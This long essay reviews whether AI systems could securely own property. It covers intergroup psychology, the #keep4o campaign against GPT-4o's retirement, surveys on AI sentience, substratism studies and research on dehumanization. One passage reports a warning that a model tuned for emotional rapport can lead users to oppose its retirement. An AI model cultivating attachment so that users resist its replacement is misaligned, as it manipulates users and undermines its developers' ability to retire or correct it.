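These theories describe how people treat other people, and Gabbiadini and colleagues concede that AI differs from any human group. It has no shared history or collective identity, and people may react to it less as a hostile tribe than as a machine that is unsettling because it seems to have intentions. *Beyond the Machine*, a review of research on human-like AI, leaves open whether people sort AIs into "us" and "them" by the same principles they use for humans.

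Some findings suggest that people do not see AI as a single group. In a 2026 meeting abstract (European Association of Social Psychology, *Social Psychology in the Age of AI*, 2026), Wingen and colleagues reported that people trusted a chatbot more when they thought it shared their politics. Veitch and colleagues found that warnings about a rival group's AI made people more tolerant of leaders who scrapped AI safety rules. People worried about a rival group's AI might defend their own side's AI and its property, and want to seize only the other side's.

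At the same meeting, Ladak and colleagues presented a scale for substratism, the bias against AI for being made of silicon. In studies with 2,129 people, this bias was weakly related or unrelated to prejudice against human groups. If hostility to AI were ordinary prejudice with a new target, the two biases should be more strongly related.

The stereotype content model can apply to nonhuman targets because it requires only that people see intentions and the ability to carry them out. McKee and colleagues point to earlier work that applied these two dimensions to animals and consumer brands. People can also envy a group that has no history. In one experiment that Cuddy and colleagues describe, people knew only the status and competitiveness of an invented immigrant group, and they envied high-status competitors most. Ladak and colleagues' results fit the rival view in one respect, since people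 with a stronger bias against AI felt more threatened by it.

This reply works better for judgements than for violence. People can see a brand as cold and capable and do nothing worse than shop elsewhere. Even for human groups, the link from envy to attack is the least certain part of the BIAS map, and the experiments on AI have mostly recorded distrust, avoidance and opposition to research, none of which takes money from an AI. In an exception that de Mello and Inzlicht reported at the EASP meeting, people who had dealt with an AI that committed a moral violation chose to punish it by removing its tokens in a trust game. They preferred this to options meant to reform or deter the AI, even though they knew it would not be aware of the punishment. However, they were paying it back for a wrong rather than acting out of envy of its success.

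## The case that AI property would be no easier to take

Resentment or indifference toward AI is not enough for its property to be taken. Someone also has to take it, and everyone else has to let them. On the third view of AI property, too few people would let this happen, because some would have grown attached to the AI, some would have money tied up with it, and many would worry that the government might take their own property next.

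### People who would miss an AI

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people were polite to computers and applied other social rules to them, a finding known as "computers are social actors". People did this even while denying that computers have minds, so someone might stand up for an AI without first deciding whether it feels anything. But defending someone's savings might demand far more of people than politeness does.

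People also feel little closeness to an AI they have just met. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Jaime Banks and Zhixin Li recruited passers-by at places such as community fairs and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion made with the app Replika. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Jackie's potential for closeness, meaning the feeling of being in step with someone, at only 2.55 on average, and its potential to inspire or improve them at 3.29. Telling people beforehand that Jackie had a deep mind raised the closeness rating somewhat but did not change the other.

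Attachment to an AI takes longer than 15 minutes to form. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reviews a 12-week study of 25 Replika users, which found that the relationships mostly developed gradually. An AI's regular users are therefore the people likely to defend it, and the clearest test of what they will do came when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, then removed it for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice. Protests did not reverse the decision this time,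 so the earlier ones had delayed the model's removal by six months.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many protesters spoke of their own rights rather than the model's. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, calling that a basic right. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest, although the data can show only that the language of lost choice and the language of protest went together.

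The posts came from just 381 accounts, and a search for #keep4o mostly finds people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the study cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users cared. The grief was not confined to English speakers. In a Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (2025), a user compared the model to a friend and described spending a morning crying.

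The campaign has also lasted. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), described a new proposal from a supporter called BlueBeba, who wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI thought the model outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever.

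That demand comes closer to defending the model itself, since published weights are hard to destroy. But anyone who downloaded them could run, alter or delete their copy. People also save old films this way without thinking that a film could own anything.

A more recent petition is entirely about customers. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice modes on 11 December. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep one of them for people who depend on it for work, education or accessibility.

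None of these campaigns concerned an AI's property, because the models had none. Whether the same people would defend an AI's bank account probably depends on what the AI used the money for. If the money paid for its servers, confiscation would end the service, and its users would have the same reason to protest as GPT-4o's users did. But if the government took the AI's savings and the service kept running, users would not lose any of the things they complained about losing in 2025.

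Devoted users can also make an AI look more dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. A member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote in a since-deleted X post that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and ought to die soon. An official who wanted to take an AI's assets could dismiss its defenders as people it had manipulated.

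If attachment is what protects AI property, the protection should be very uneven. A companion AI with a million regular users would be fairly safe, at least from any seizure that interrupted the service. A bond-trading program that talked to nobody would have no users attached to it, though it might well own more property.

### People with money at stake

The bond trader would still have business partners. Robin Hanson described how such ties protect a group in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, an Overcoming Bias post that followed up his *Prefer Law to Values*. A well-connected group would hear early about a plan to rob it, and could retaliate or point the planners toward another victim. Its ruin would also hurt many people outside it.

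An AI that ran a business would have a bank, suppliers, customers and perhaps human part-owners. Suppose it holds $10 million in cash and computers, but owes a bank $6 million and has taken $2 million from customers for work it hasn't done. Seizing everything would cost the bank and the customers $8 million, and they would go to court. A careful government would pay them first, as a bankruptcy court does, and keep the remaining $2 million, which would leave the creditors with nothing to complain about.

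So creditors protect what an AI owes better than what it has saved. An AI that feared confiscation might be better off staying in debt, but the argument that owning property would keep AIs peaceful depends on their having savings they would hate to lose.

Some of an AI's business partners would even gain from a seizure. Anyone who had borrowed from the AI would be glad to see it disappear. After the massacre of York's Jews in 1190, the attackers burned the records of local people's debts to Jewish lenders. The AI's competitors would be pleased too. Business ties give an AI enemies as well as friends, and which group is larger depends on whether it mostly borrows or lends, and on whether it sells to people or competes with them.

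AI assets already have rich defenders in politics, though at least one has reportedly backed away under pressure. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on American elections. It has spent tens of millions of dollars, partly against candidates who want to halt the building of data centres. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised it $50 million, and that Brockman is now reported to be going back on the promise after intense public criticism.

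Those defenders are protecting companies' property, and they might take the other side if AIs owned property themselves. Under the present law that Salib and Goldstein describe, every dollar an AI kept as wages would be a dollar lost to the company that owns the AI. AI companies could easily become the best-funded opponents of letting AIs own property.

Guive Assadi suggested a compromise on AXRP in which the company would hold a stake of less than 100% in its AI. The company would then lose money whenever somebody robbed the AI, and it would have lawyers and lobbyists to prevent that. Researchers have tried a small version of this by letting a person collect what a machine earns in an economic game. But even a company with a stake might not object to a tax that fell only on the AI's share.

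If this argument is right, governments will prefer to take AI property in ways that don't cause losses for the AI's human partners, such as capping its savings or transferring its shares to the state. They will rarely seize everything an AI has, and AIs with large savings and few partners will lose the most.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi makes the most ambitious argument in the essay on AI property rights last edited in January 2026. It treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to, and it does not rely on friends or business partners.

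Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win a civil war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave them alone mainly because taking their property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

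Assadi cites Russia as evidence, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause. A bigger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks targeted almost every owner, whereas the proposal about Alaska would single out one group.

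Assadi argues that AIs would leave human property alone, even when human labour has become worthless. Any AI can expect a newer model to surpass it some day, so if it joined in robbing people because they were no longer useful, it would help establish a rule that could later ruin it. An AI too capable ever to become obsolete might still hold back, because weaker AIs that feared for their own savings could refuse to work for the same pay.

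Hanson had reached a similar conclusion in 2009. *Prefer Law to Values* compares living among very capable robots to retiring abroad, where laws that keep thieves away matter much more than how the locals answer a survey about their values. In a follow-up, he asks why short people do not kill all the tall people tonight. He answers that they would have to organize in secret, and that the killing would make the next such plot easier, perhaps one against blond people.

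#### Turning the argument round

Both writers were explaining why AIs would not rob people. Their reasoning would stop people from robbing AIs only if human property owners saw the seizure of an AI's savings as a threat to their own property.

An AI that helps to rob obsolete humans can expect to become obsolete itself, but a human who helps to rob AIs does not expect to become an AI. Hanson met this difficulty while teaching law and economics. *Prefer Law to Values* reports that most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, easily killed and low in status. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. This was only one class, taught long before chatbots.

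Some human owners might still be nervous. A corporation is also an artificial person that feels nothing, so its shareholders might dislike a ruling that let the state void the property of another kind. Someone whose pension is in a fund run by an AI might not be sure whose money the government meant to take. These worries are plausible, but a well-drafted law could calm them by stating that it applied only to assets no human or human-owned firm had a claim on.

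The main objection to the argument is that governments have often dispossessed one group while everyone else's property stayed secure. In 1942 the United States forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast out of their homes. Many had to sell farms and shops for a fraction of their value, while their neighbours carried on buying and building. The researcher Katja Grace explained how this can happen in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, and society has no other boundary as clear, then looting them may look like "a good stopping point on a slippery slope", and nobody outside the boundary needs to be afraid. The boundary between people and machines is among the most obvious, so taking AI property might not make people fear for their own.

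Assadi's examples support the objection better than they answer it. One is the pastor Martin Niemöller, who wrote the famous lines about not speaking out when "they" came for other people. Niemöller initially supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it went after Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a warning that persecution spreads. But Niemöller was not alarmed by what happened to the first victims, so his example also shows that the warning can come too late to help them.

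The Cherokee removal similarly alarmed the other tribes, but white landowners had no reason to think that Jackson would take their farms. By analogy, seizing one AI's savings would frighten other AIs much more than it would frighten people.

AIs' fear of seizure could still restrain people if the AIs could act on it. Suppose a country's wealth is five times its yearly income, and AIs hold 2% of the wealth. Seizing all of the AIs' share would bring in a tenth of a year's income, once. If AIs then worked less, or charged more to cover the risk, and this kept national income 2% lower than it would have been, the country would be worse off after five years. A government facing an election in four years might take the money anyway. If the law gave AIs no right to refuse work, there would be no such loss to deter anyone.

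#### Where the line falls

The objection is strongest if people and AIs face each other as two blocs, and Assadi denies that they must. There are countless ways to divide the world, and most never lead to war. Companies and countries would contain both people and AIs, so a conflict might set one mixed group against another. On this account, the danger comes from the sudden appearance of a sharply separate society of powerful AIs, which gradual progress makes less likely.

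But Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights could create the division between humans and AIs that people fear. Slave revolts often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. In 1804 Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered all the French there killed, because slavery had made being French the distinction that mattered. An AI without rights would likewise share an interest with every other AI but with no human.

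The same dividing line would help people who wanted to take from AIs, though Assadi does not pursue the point. A law that bars AIs from owning anything makes clear both whose property is safe and who the targets are. Grace thought it would be "terrible" to build such a division into the law from the start. She preferred a world with many kinds of robots, some of them part human, in which trade and friendship would make it hard to guess who would side with whom. Hanson had already drawn the same lesson in 1994 for uploads, computer copies of human minds, warning against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

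The argument is weakest for the first AIs to save anything, because they would have the least protection. Human owners would have most reason to worry about AI property being taken once it was thoroughly mixed up with their own, which could take decades. At first the amounts would be small, and any law on the subject would have to mention AIs by name.

This argument is also weak when property is taken gradually. Assadi accepted on AXRP that taking part of a group's property can be economically rational. Assadi's example was the Cherokee policy that Jackson abandoned, which amounted to a partly forced sale of land and was not necessarily just. A special tax of 3% a year on AI wealth would hardly frighten human property owners, but over 20 years it would take about 46% of an AI's savings if they earned nothing.

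The coordination argument makes a testable prediction. If people see an attack on AI property as a threat to all property, the prices of unrelated shares and houses should fall when a government announces such an attack, and business groups with no interest in AI should oppose it. If Grace's worry is right, those prices would barely move.

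## How much mind people see in AI, and whether they care

Grace's boundary between people and machines is easiest to maintain if people believe that AI feels little or nothing. The argument for easier seizure starts from the same belief. In surveys, most Americans either share this belief or are unsure, but a sizeable minority already disagrees.

### What the surveys find

The longest-running evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, has repeated since 2021. Sentience here means the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, which surveyed 3,500 American adults in total. They describe the results as the first nationally representative survey data on sentient AI.

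For the main 2023 wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) questioned 1,169 adults in April and May, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. They compared 93 answers and scores with those from 2021 and found significant changes in only nine. People saw more mind in existing AIs, mainly because they rated them better at thinking analytically, and they felt more threatened. The median guess for when sentient AI would arrive fell from ten years away to five, but that change was not statistically significant. Chatbots seem to have raised people's estimate of AI's agency more than of its experience.

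*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the newest published wave, which surveyed 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. When asked whether sentient robots or AIs already existed, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. When asked whether they were possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. The same people gave current AIs an average mind rating of about 46 out of 100. This rating combines thinking with feeling, so someone who gave AI 80 for thinking and only 12 for feeling would come out at 46.

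Another survey asked for probabilities, which are more precise than "not sure." *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. In May 2024, respondents gave these median estimates of the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist.

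| | American public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Never | 25% | 10% |

The averages for 2024 were well above the medians, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, so a minority in each group must have given much higher figures. Some respondents were instead asked for the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The public and the researchers both put a 50% chance at 2050. This version did not let people answer "never", which may have made some forecasts too early, but Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions after fitting a curve to each person's answers.

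The first step of the argument for easier seizure therefore described most Americans fairly well in 2024, but few of them were certain. It may also be getting less accurate. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a majority of the public said an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of the researchers said required it. As AIs take on such work, the public will have to conclude either that the machines feel or that the work never required feeling. The second conclusion is easier, and people have already reached it about chess.

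### Which AI, and who is asking

Answers also depend on which AI people have in mind. In the 2023 wave of AIMS, moral concern differed significantly between almost every pair of AI types respondents rated, which ranged from cleaning robots and virtual avatars to exact digital copies of human brains. The type of AI explained only about 5% of the variation in answers, far less than differences between respondents did.

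Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, complains that most social science treats AI as one thing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* instead mapped how people saw mind and morality in 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Summarizing such work in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) report that AIs occupy a fairly narrow band on a range from rocks to humans, with noticeable differences within that band.

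Anthis and colleagues studied the frames, or ready-made interpretations, that people use to make sense of AI. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the three main disputes they found is about AI's mind, with frames ranging from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind".

Whether people think an AI could own property depends largely on how they frame it. People don't expect a tool to own money, but they might imagine an artificial coworker having savings. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people default to familiar frames. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would face this problem, because it takes the nuanced position that AIs should have the right to own property whether or not they feel anything. The interviews and articles show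 which frames were in circulation, but not how many people held each one.

Survey results depend on the choice of respondents. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to a second group of 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Although they used Prolific's "representative sample" option, the answers differed significantly from the first group's on 82% of the items. Only 11% of the Prolific users said that sentient AI already existed. They also saw less mind in AI, felt less moral concern for it and thought it less threatening than the first group did.

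Greater familiarity with AI does not seem to explain why Prolific users showed less moral concern for it than the national sample did. More of them had held a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, against 29% of the national sample), but within the survey, people with more exposure to AI tended to show *more* concern for it. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so adjusting for them does not remove it. Much of the psychology of AI relies on Prolific, so its studies may understate both the public's concern for AI and its fear of AI.

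### Does seeing a mind make people care?

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among researchers. The public's median estimate of the chance that such an AI will exist by 2100 is lower, at 60%, so the typical respondent would not be confident enough even then. The comparison is loose because the forecast was about whether any such AI would exist, and people could be more or less confident about a particular one.

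Respondents also considered an AI they were already confident had subjective experience. Strong majorities wanted it to be accountable for its actions, and more people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect and legal protection. They were least supportive of giving it autonomy and political rights. Support for protecting such AIs was far below support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses, which keep their property without much public sympathy.

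#### Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026) is the most direct test of whether seeing a mind in AI makes people care about it. It reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults from Prolific. Everyone read about an imaginary assistant called Corion, which did calculations and looked up information.

In the first experiment, with 254 people, half read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and that it had once stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat after a breeze cooled the room. The other half read that it could do nothing on its own. In the second experiment, with 256 people, some read that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and others that it felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

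The descriptions changed what people thought of Corion's mind a great deal and what they thought AIs were owed only a little.

| | If Corion was autonomous | If Corion was sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of its mind (0–100) | up 28 | up 45 |
| Agreement that fairness applies to AIs (1–7) | up 0.5 | up 0.4 |
| Agreement that AIs deserve respectful treatment (1–7) | up 0.6 | up 0.3 (not significant) |
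| Belief that AI may harm people (1–7) | up 0.5 | up 0.5 |

The changes were small partly because the last three questions were about robots and AIs in general. A person could decide that Corion deserved better without changing their mind about the others. The measure of respectful treatment included a statement that physically damaging AIs without their consent is wrong, which is close to the question of destroying an AI's equipment. It did not cover money, so someone could agree with every item and still see nothing wrong with emptying an AI's account.

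The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, combined the descriptions, so that Corion could be autonomous, sentient, both or neither. In the larger one, whether Corion was described as sentient explained about half of the variation in ratings of its mind, but only about 2% of the variation in views on how to treat AIs. Describing Corion as either autonomous or sentient raised concern for AIs, and describing it as both did not raise concern significantly further.

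People showed some concern for AIs described only as autonomous, which does not quite fit Gray and colleagues' finding that experience drew protection and agency drew blame. This is probably partly because people infer sentience from autonomy and vice versa. Those who read only that Corion acted independently rated it about 30 points higher on sentience, and those who read only that it could feel rated it about 37 points higher on autonomy.

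The same inference may explain why people fear sentient AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public said that AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it, and only 14% disagreed. In the second Corion experiment, where participants read nothing about the AI's autonomy, sentience made it seem more harmful. Sentience no longer had that effect in the third and fourth, where the description covered autonomy separately. Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was tiny in the largest one.

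So people could most easily care about an AI without fearing it if it could feel but did not act for itself. Such an AI would have little use for a bank account. An AI that earned and invested money would have to be autonomous, which would bring it a little more moral concern and some extra suspicion.

People may also give an AI less credit than a human for being useful. At the EASP meeting, Miazek and Bocian described three experiments in which 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions. Participants tended to see an unfair decision-maker as more moral when the unfairness benefited them. This bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI, and the difference was linked to participants seeing less mind in the AI and liking it less. If that holds outside the laboratory, people would be less loyal to an AI that made them richer than to a human who did the same.

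### When the mind is the same and the material is not

The Corion experiments leave open whether people would care more if they were sure there was a mind. Research on substratism tests this by describing an AI that is like a human or an animal in every respect except what it is made of. *Substratism* (2026) reports in full five studies by Ladak and colleagues, all preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan of analysis beforehand.

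The researchers began with a large pool of statements about the moral standing of AIs and cut it to eight. Answers to the eight tended to rise and fall together, so a single score can represent a person's bias against AIs, or substratism. Two further studies with new participants confirmed this. Scores varied widely, so substratism is far from universal, and an AI facing seizure might encounter some people with very little of it.

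In the last two studies, people with stronger substratism were more inclined to put humans and animals ahead of AIs, both in moral dilemmas and in donations to charity. Their scores also predicted whether they chose to learn about a charity for AI rights and its petition.

The physicist and science communicator Sabine Hossenfelder summarized the dilemmas in a post on X, which O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, copied to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. By her account, participants imagined perfect computer copies of people and pigs that could think, remember, enjoy themselves and suffer just as the originals could. Participants would rather save one living person than roughly 1,000 digital ones, and they made the same choice for pigs.

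Loyalty to our own kind could explain the choice between biological and digital humans, but it cannot explain why someone would let 1,000 digital pigs die to save one biological pig, unless "our own kind" includes everything that is alive.

The figures have at least two possible explanations. People may accept that the copies feel and still give them very little weight, or they may not accept it, whatever the instructions say. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) supports the second explanation. Across six experiments, people thought that robots indistinguishable from humans lacked consciousness and a soul because they were not biological organisms. People believed a living body's claim to be conscious, but not a robot's. In two further experiments, the bias persisted when the robots did purely mechanical work and when the researchers reminded people how useful a robot's abilities, such as its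 superior memory, would be.

In the short run, the two readings mean much the same for an AI hoping to keep its savings, but they differ on what could change. If people discount evidence of a machine's feelings once they learn what it is made of, neither better evidence nor more expressive machines will do much. If they believe the machine has feelings but give those feelings little weight, moral argument could persuade them to give more, as campaigns for animals have slowly done.

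Part of the gap may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that people assume a digital human can be restored from a backup, so losing one is less final than a death. The dilemmas also put lives in direct competition, and people don't ordinarily have to rob an AI to save a human. But a politician could create that choice by proposing to spend AIs' savings on hospitals.

#### What kind of prejudice this is

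Ladak and colleagues found a weak link between substratism and other prejudices. People who are hostile to one ethnic minority are more likely to be hostile to others, and psychologists trace this to general dispositions, such as a liking for hierarchy between groups. But these dispositions do little to predict who looks down on AI.

The result means that bigots are not especially likely to lead an attack on AI property, so a politician who wins votes by blaming immigrants cannot assume the same voters will respond to blaming AIs. Tolerant people are not especially likely to defend AI property either. Human minorities have often found allies among people who opposed prejudice on principle, but those principles seem to do little to reduce substratism. Someone could campaign against racism for a lifetime and see no connection to the confiscation of an AI's money.

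These findings don't rule out AI becoming an outgroup. The scale measures how much people think AIs matter morally, not how much they dislike them, and people can care little about something's interests without being hostile to it, as most do with lobsters. Substratism was, however, associated with feeling threatened by AI. The findings suggest that hostility to AI, where it develops, will come from feeling threatened and from beliefs about what machines are, and will need an explanation separate from low moral concern.

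### Whether concern is rising or falling

According to Pauketat's end-of-year summary, perceptions of mind in AI and concern for AI welfare rose significantly in the AIMS survey between 2021 and 2023. The 2023 report, which compared the answers question by question, shows a more uneven change. Concern for most specific kinds of AI rose slightly, but the increase was significant only for animal-like companion robots. Support for welfare standards and the belief that sentient AIs deserve respect fell slightly, though these declines could be due to chance.

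Pauketat and colleagues suggest that alarm about AI's dangers may crowd out concern for its interests. In the 2021 wave, people who favoured more caution about developing AI tended to show less concern for future sentient AIs. If alarm does have this effect, publicity about accidents and rogue systems would make AIs' property less safe, even if none of the AIs involved owned anything. The evidence so far is one correlation and one trend that was not statistically significant.

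Support for banning the development of sentient AI has grown more steadily, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. It is hard to tell whether this reflects growing concern for AI. Some people want a ban because a sentient AI might suffer and others because it might be dangerous, but AIMS counts such support as a form of moral consideration. Differences between samples can also create false trends. Support in the 2024 Prolific group was 57%, so comparing it with the 2023 national figure would suggest a five-point fall, when national support actually rose by four points.

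A reliable answer therefore requires asking the same questions of the same kind of sample over several years. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025, which will help. The most relevant index measures views on how people should treat sentient AIs. In 2024 it averaged 3.98 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly the neutral midpoint, while the index for perceived threat averaged 4.72. If the treatment index rose along with ratings of mind, the first step in the argument for easier seizure would be failing. If only ratings of mind rose, people would be coming to see AI as they see farm animals, whose feelings they acknowledge but mostly disregard.

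Repeated donation choices like those in *Substratism* would be better evidence of concern for AI than agreement with statements, because people would have to give something up to show it. Comparing age groups would also be useful. If people who grew up talking to chatbots have lower substratism scores than their parents, and keep them as they get older, concern should rise as one generation replaces another, even if no individual changes their mind.

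## Whether denying people's minds leads to violence and theft

People who see little mind in AI might still not steal from it. Low concern for AI makes its property easier to take only if it also makes people more willing to do harm or to stand by while others do. Psychologists have studied that link in human victims for half a century. They agree that persecutors often call their victims animals or vermin, but they dispute whether the persecutors believe it and whether the belief leads to violence.

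### The classic claim

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman argued in 1973, five years after American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, that most people feel a strong inhibition against killing and that dehumanization weakens it. As Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Kelman thought dehumanization did this by depriving victims of a unique identity and of any connection with their attackers.

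In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, students punished a group of people for bad decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks, and chose how strong to make them. Students who first overheard someone call the group a "rotten, animalistic bunch" gave stronger shocks than students who heard a neutral description. The insult probably also made the group less likeable, and Landry and colleagues point out that the experimenters did not account for dislike. The students also gained nothing from the shocks, so the experiment is weak evidence about theft.

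In Harris and Fiske's 2006 brain scans, mentioned earlier, photographs of homeless people and drug addicts activated areas associated with disgust but not an area involved in thinking about other minds. Harris and Fiske later suggested that seeing people this way helps make atrocities possible. But the participants only looked at pictures. Most passers-by who give a homeless man no thought do not rob him, so a missing brain response is weak evidence about violence.

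### Why persecutors might need human victims

Critics of the theory argue that people who truly took their victims for vermin would be indifferent to their suffering. Such people would have no reason to humiliate their victims, make them watch one another suffer or put them through a show trial, all of which persecutors have done. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) summarize this objection in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*.

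In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the best-known critique of that hypothesis, the psychologist Harriet Over notes that persecutors also describe their victims as criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. She thinks calling someone a rat may simply be a strong way of expressing hatred.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar case in his essay *The Root of All Cruelty?* (2017). He draws on *Virtuous Violence*, in which the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that people often hurt others because they think it is right. If a man kills his wife's murderer, revenge makes sense to him because he knows the murderer is human.

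The philosopher Kate Manne argues that the theory overstates how far recognizing people as human leads others to treat them decently, according to The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021). One of her examples is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and called it revenge on women who had ignored him. His anger depended on knowing that women could think and choose, because an object cannot reject anyone.

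The philosopher David Livingstone Smith accepts that much dehumanizing talk is only insult, but argues in Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* (2022) that some of it is sincere. His example is the German paediatrician Werner Catel, who said in 1964 that doctors accused of murdering mentally disabled children under the Nazis could not have murdered them because the children were not human. Smith traces his dispute with Manne to a disagreement about how consistent people are. If people's beliefs must be consistent, someone who puts a victim on trial cannot also think the victim is subhuman. Smith thinks people are inconsistent enough to see a victim as both human and subhuman.

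Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) defend the field more bluntly, calling the target of Over's critique "an unrecognizable straw man" in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*. But the field's large body of research on infrahumanization has turned out to be fragile. Infrahumanization is a subtle bias in which people credit outgroups with fewer of the emotions they consider uniquely human, such as melancholy. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (2025) reassessed this research and found problems with close to 80% of the findings it covered. Participants may simply have been attributing the more positive emotions to their own group.

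The critics' best examples all involve hatred. Their argument applies much less to a person who has nothing against the victim but stands to gain, which is more likely the case for someone thinking of emptying an AI's bank account.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Rai and colleagues distinguished instrumental violence (harm for gain) from moral violence (harm as punishment) in five experiments. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as a failure to see another's mind. Participants used five-point scales to rate how much the victims could plan, feel pain, love and hate, so the measure did not include insults. All participants were Americans recruited online and paid 25 cents each.

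In the first two experiments, participants rated how much they approved of a real practice and then how much mind they saw in its victims. The table gives the correlation between the two ratings. A negative correlation means that people who saw less mind in the victims tended to approve more.

| | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Four practices (187 people) | −0.39 (buying sweatshop goods, experimenting on animals) | −0.01 (executing murderers, killing enemy soldiers) |
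| Drone strikes (101 people) | −0.34 (when Iraqi civilians die) | 0.11 (when ISIS terrorists die) |

Neither figure in the right-hand column differs significantly from zero. The drone strikes are the better comparison because only the victims differ. In a separate pilot, 96 people confirmed that they saw the civilian deaths as a means to an end and the terrorists' deaths as deserved.

These results are only correlations, so the third experiment varied the description of the victim. The researchers asked 363 people to imagine a chance to break a stranger's thumb anonymously. Some would receive $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read about John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure". The rest read only about "a man".

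People were more willing to hurt the nameless man for money (4.64 on a seven-point scale) than to hurt John for money (3.90). When the harm was a punishment, the description made almost no difference (4.04 and 4.13). But the test of whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.086, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The evidence that denying someone's mind makes people more willing to hurt them for money is therefore stronger than the evidence that punishment is different.

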